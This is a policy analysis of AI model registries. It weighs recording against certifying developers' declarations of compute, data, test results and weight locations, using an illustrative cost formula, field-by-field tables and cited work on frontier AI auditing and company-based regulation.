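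The AI Office has advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The office takes months to recruit and hires only EU citizens. Britain's AI Security Institute pays above normal civil service rates and accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. It had around 250 employees by August 2025, about 90 of them technical. A registrar that wants its own engineers would probably need similar freedom over pay and nationality.

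### Delay and ageing

If a registrar withholds an entry until it has been checked, the entry may arrive too late to be useful. In the earlier example, a small trusted cluster took about 174 days to re-run 60 segments of model Y's training. OpenAI released o3-mini a few months after o1, and the smaller model matched o1 in mathematics and coding. A registrar that took half a year to check each model would sometimes certify one that customers had already stopped buying. It can avoid most of this problem by publishing the entry at once, marked as unchecked, and adding the certificate later.

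Some certified facts also go out of date sooner than others. A compute figure recorded with its date stays true, but a statement about Y's safeguards or test results may not survive the next update. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. A registry could do the same by linking each certified test result to the hash of the version tested, although changing the filters around a model would not change that hash.

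### Secrets and theft

To check a declaration, a certifier has to see information that competitors and foreign governments would like to have. The compute total reveals how much a developer spends on training, and the data and training logs reveal much of its method. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that identified 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. It also describes a case in which an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a badly configured system during a compliance review and later used the weakness to reach Capital One's banking data.

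A registry adds to this risk by collecting several developers' secrets in one place. A thief who broke into its files might learn where every frontier developer keeps its weights and how it protects them. The registrar can reduce the damage by keeping only its conclusions and leaving the evidence with the developer. Homewood and colleagues suggest having reviewers read documents in a secure room, recording which files they open, and dividing the work so that no reviewer sees everything. The developer would still have to preserve the evidence, with hashes on file, in case of a later dispute.

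### False confidence

A customer who sees that the registrar has certified Y's compute might assume that Y is safe and skip its own tests. Even a reader who understands what the certificate covers will trust the figure more because it is certified, and so will lose more if the certifier missed an error.

Company audits show how often this can happen. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that had to correct unreliable accounts. Auditors had earlier given 34% of them an adverse opinion on their internal controls and the other 66% a favourable one. Auditors probably do better overall, because the sample leaves out companies whose auditors caught the problem before publication. But investors in the 66% might have been more careful with no opinion at all.

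### What it costs only to record

A registrar that only records entries spends little, and most of the burden falls on other people. Some of them will act on false figures, and such figures may be common if the registry resembles Companies House, where an estimated 15–20% of companies have incorrect information.

Honest developers also lose out. Suppose X and a rival each train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the safety duties above 10^26 cost $20 million a year. If X declares the true figure and the rival declares 9 × 10^25, X spends $20 million a year that its rival avoids by lying.

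Buyers who can't tell good declarations from bad ones may also distrust all of them. After Congress relaxed disclosure rules for young companies in 2012, those companies discounted their shares more steeply when going public than similar companies had before, according to a study that GAO reviewed. Congress changed several rules at once, so the lack of an auditor's confirmation may explain only part of the discount.

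Governments may then use the declared compute figures to write rules. The EU is reviewing its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If developers had understated their compute, officials relying on the declared figures would underestimate how many models were above any proposed threshold.

### A simple comparison

Let p be the chance that an entry is materially false, and L the total loss if people rely on it. If the registrar only records the entry, the expected loss is:

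pL

If the registrar certifies the entry, it pays c for the check, which catches a share d of false entries. Those it misses do more harm than before because readers trust them more, and r stands for this extra harm as a fraction of L. The expected cost is:

c + (1 − d)pL(1 + r)

The numbers used here are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose L is $200 million, c is $3 million, d is 0.8 and r is 0.5. If 5% of entries are false, recording costs $10 million per entry on average and certifying costs $6 million, half for the check and half for the errors it misses. If only 1% are false, recording costs $2 million and certifying $3.6 million. Certifying pays once p exceeds:

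c ÷ (L × [1 − (1 − d)(1 + r)]) = 3 ÷ (200 × 0.7) ≈ 2.1%

That is not a high threshold. GAO reports that between 1.5% and 4% of American listed companies, depending on their type, had to make material corrections to their accounts in an average year from 2014 to 2016. Auditors had already examined those accounts, so the share with errors before the audit must have been higher. Errors may be even more common in compute figures, because developers have less practice calculating them and the rules on what to count are new.

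The result depends heavily on how many false entries the check catches.

| Share of false entries caught (d) | Certifying pays if the share of false entries exceeds |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 2.1% |
| 60% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 40% | 15% |
| One-third or less | Never |

If the check catches less than a third of errors, certifying does net harm even when the check is free, because the extra trust does more damage than the check prevents. Readers who misunderstand the certificate can also cancel out the benefit of the check. Even if the check catches 80% of errors (d = 80%), certifying has no net benefit when each missed error does five times as much harm as it would have done in a recorded entry. Clear wording on the certificate is therefore as valuable as a good deal of engineering work on the check.

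A certifier's average success rate can also overstate how much of the loss its checks address. Only 7% of material corrections to company accounts between 2013 and 2022 involved fraud, according to a report that GAO cites, so most were presumably mistakes. Suppose 90% of false compute entries are mistakes, of which the certifier catches 85%, and 10% are lies, of which it catches 35%. It then catches 80% of false entries overall. But if lies cause half the total loss, the entries it catches account for only 60% of that loss, and certifying is worthwhile only above 3.8%.

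### What the formula leaves out

Deterrence strengthens the case for certification, and delay weakens it. In the main example, if the prospect of a check halved the number of false entries, certification would be worth its cost once 1.8% of entries would otherwise have been false. If the certificate arrived halfway through a model's commercial life, when half of any loss had already occurred, the example's original break-even rate would double to 4.3%.

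Secrecy and security could matter more than either. A one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking secrets worth $5 billion amounts to an average loss of $5 million, which is more than the check costs. Including that loss would raise the break-even point to 5.7%. A registrar might therefore do better with a cheaper check that never touches the training data, even if it catches somewhat fewer errors.

The formula also treats a caught error as harmless and leaves out the chance that a certifier rejects a true entry. In practice, a certifier will sometimes reject a true figure, and the developer will pay for the dispute.

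### Field by field

The table applies the same reasoning to eight fields. The ratings are judgements from the evidence on each kind of check, not measurements.

| Field | What a check can establish | Cost and exposure | Harm if false | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer identity | Almost everything | Low | Officials pursue the wrong company | Certify |
| Company owners | The registered shareholders, but often not the people behind them | Low to moderate | Someone controls the developer unseen | Certify the shareholders and record the rest |
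| Existence of a run | That large-scale training took place, if an independent cloud provider has records | Moderate | Usually small, since developers seldom gain by inventing a run | Record, and certify along with compute |
| Compute | A range, or a position above or below a threshold | High | Large near a threshold, smaller elsewhere | Certify near thresholds |
| Training data | The amount, and parts of the content | High, with valuable secrets exposed | Varies with the claim | Record, with a hash filed for later checks |
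| Test results | That a named evaluator got these results from this version | Moderate, but repeated for each version | Large, and easily misread as "safe" | Certify the test, not the model's safety |
| Location of weights | That a copy was at a site on a date | Moderate, with a high risk if thieves see the entry | Large if weak security goes unnoticed | Record confidentially and inspect when needed |
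| Absence of other runs | Very little without a chip register | Very high | Very large | Don't certify; publish what the search covered |

An identity check might cost $10,000 and catch 95% of errors. If each false identity caused a $10 million loss and the certificate created no extra false confidence, the check would pay for itself if more than about one entry in 1,000 were false.

The absence of other runs is at the other extreme. In the earlier example, a registrar had only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre. If it then certified that no other runs existed, and r was again 0.5, the expected loss would be a fifth higher than if it had said nothing, even if the search were free. The search is still worthwhile because it might find something, but the registrar should report only where it looked and not certify that no other runs exist.

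### The case for keeping the register light and private

McKernon and colleagues would limit the work for developers by letting them group models into families and keep full information up to date only for the most capable model on each measurable dimension. A government could set up such a registry without waiting for trusted clusters or a new profession of compute auditors. It would learn far more than it knows now, and it would have a written record of any false statements developers made to the registry.

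Keeping entries confidential also means that a false figure misleads fewer people, because if only trained officials can read the figures, few people can mistake them for a guarantee. But those officials are then almost the only people who could notice the error, and under a purely declaratory system they have nothing to compare the figure with. The case for a light register is therefore strongest for facts that developers have no reason to misstate, and weakest for a compute figure just below a threshold.

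### The case for verification

Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", because this has worked badly in other industries. They say publishing more information wouldn't be enough, because many important details are rightly confidential and only experts can interpret them. They want independent auditors with deep access to non-public information, including how a company allocates its compute. Their proposal is mainly about safety and security practices, but the argument also applies to registry entries.

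The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Even strong supporters of verification therefore accept that no auditor can yet rule out a determined and skilful lie. The paper recommends starting with the lowest level, which it equates with the best current practice, and soon moving the leading companies to the next. Several of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain work from the proposal, which is a reason to look for independent evidence. The Gujarat experiment provides some, since checks there made reports much more honest once the auditors no longer depended on the factories.

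### The case for regulating companies instead of models

Some critics think that certifying compute would mean verifying the wrong number. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers as companies, rather than regulating models above a compute threshold. For example, the rules could cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

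They argue first that training compute is becoming a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and models like it improve further when they have more computing power for each question. Training compute is also getting harder to define. If a model keeps learning after release, all the computing that its customers use might count as training. If a model above the threshold discovers a better design, and the developer uses that design to train a second model below the threshold, a legislature would have to decide whether the second model has the same status as the first.

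Developers would exploit these uncertainties to stay below the threshold, and regulators would respond with audits. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such audits to burden companies and take up scarce officials' time without making anyone much safer. In the formula's terms, they think L is small for a false compute figure, so certifying compute figures would rarely be worthwhile.

They add that many risks come from the company rather than from any particular model. A developer might protect a valuable algorithm poorly, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee, and a registry entry for one of its models would show none of this. Under their approach, a developer would report at regular intervals, and before major decisions, on any major new capabilities in whatever it was training or using. Officials would not need to decide whether a changed model was "new".

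A developer might evade company-based rules by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries, but courts already look through such arrangements in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect them to be obvious among so few companies. They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities might spread to cheaper models from smaller companies. They accept that company-based rules might then be inadequate on their own, though still necessary.

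A registrar would find a trigger of $1 billion in spending on advanced AI research easier to certify than compute, because auditors already examine companies' spending and the largest developers are far above that threshold. A company such as Google would still need some judgement to separate this research from its other work. But an insurer or a foreign government couldn't learn anything about a particular model from a list of companies. Someone would also have to check what the companies reported about their capabilities, which is harder to verify than compute.

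Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a compromise in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP brings the whole company under the law. New York similarly combines a compute threshold with a revenue test. If a company has already far exceeded the threshold, the exact compute of its next model matters much less to its legal duties, so certifying that figure matters much less too.

### Mixed designs

A registry can check some entries and not others. Suppose it holds 30 compute figures. Five are close to a threshold and each has a 20% chance of being false, while the other 25 each have a 2% chance. The table shows the expected combined cost of checks and losses, using the same illustrative costs as before. In the last column, the prospect of a check halves the number of false entries among developers who might face one.

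| Design | Checks | Total cost if checks deter nobody | Total cost if they deter half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record all 30 | 0 | $300 million | $300 million |
| Certify all 30 | 30 | $180 million | $135 million |
| Certify the five near a threshold | 5 | $175 million | $145 million |
| Check six of the 30 at random | 6 | $276 million | $147 million |
| Certify the five and check five of the others at random | 10 | $176 million | $103 million |

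If checks don't deter misreporting, certifying only the entries near a threshold costs slightly less than certifying everything, because checking the other entries costs slightly more than it saves. But a developer that knew the rule could avoid a check by declaring a figure well below the threshold. If the other entries were checked at random, that developer could no longer be sure of avoiding a check, so combining the two works best when checks do deter misreporting.

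Random checks alone work almost entirely through deterrence. If the registry checks one entry in five and catches 80% of the false ones it checks, a lie has a 16% chance of being discovered. If the lie saves the developer $20 million, the penalty has to exceed $125 million to make lying unprofitable on average. Checking six of 30 entries also reveals little about the other 24. If ten of the 30 were false, six perfect checks would still miss all ten about 7% of the time.

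The registrar could also decide whom to check based on how much it already knows about them. Christoph notes that the European Commission plans to send more information requests to companies that haven't signed its code of practice for general-purpose models. Targeting checks this way saves effort, but a company could sign the code partly to attract less attention, so the registrar should keep some checks random.

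A third approach is to certify an entry only when a relying party asks. This avoids checks that nobody needs, and the party that asks can pay. But the cost may stop people from asking even when a check is worthwhile. Suppose ten customers would each lose $20 million from a false figure, 5% of figures are false, and a certificate would cut each customer's expected loss from $1 million to $300,000. No customer would pay $3 million alone to save $700,000, although together they would save $7 million. Sharing the fee would solve this, but no customer represents the members of the public whom a dangerous model might harm.

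A regulator should therefore also be able to request certification, without paying a fee. The AI Office could use its existing investigative powers, which include interviewing employees, according to Financial Express. The office would only have to publish what it checked and what it found to turn an inquiry into a certificate. Developers must keep their logs and hashes of the log files from the start, because a request may come a year after training finishes.
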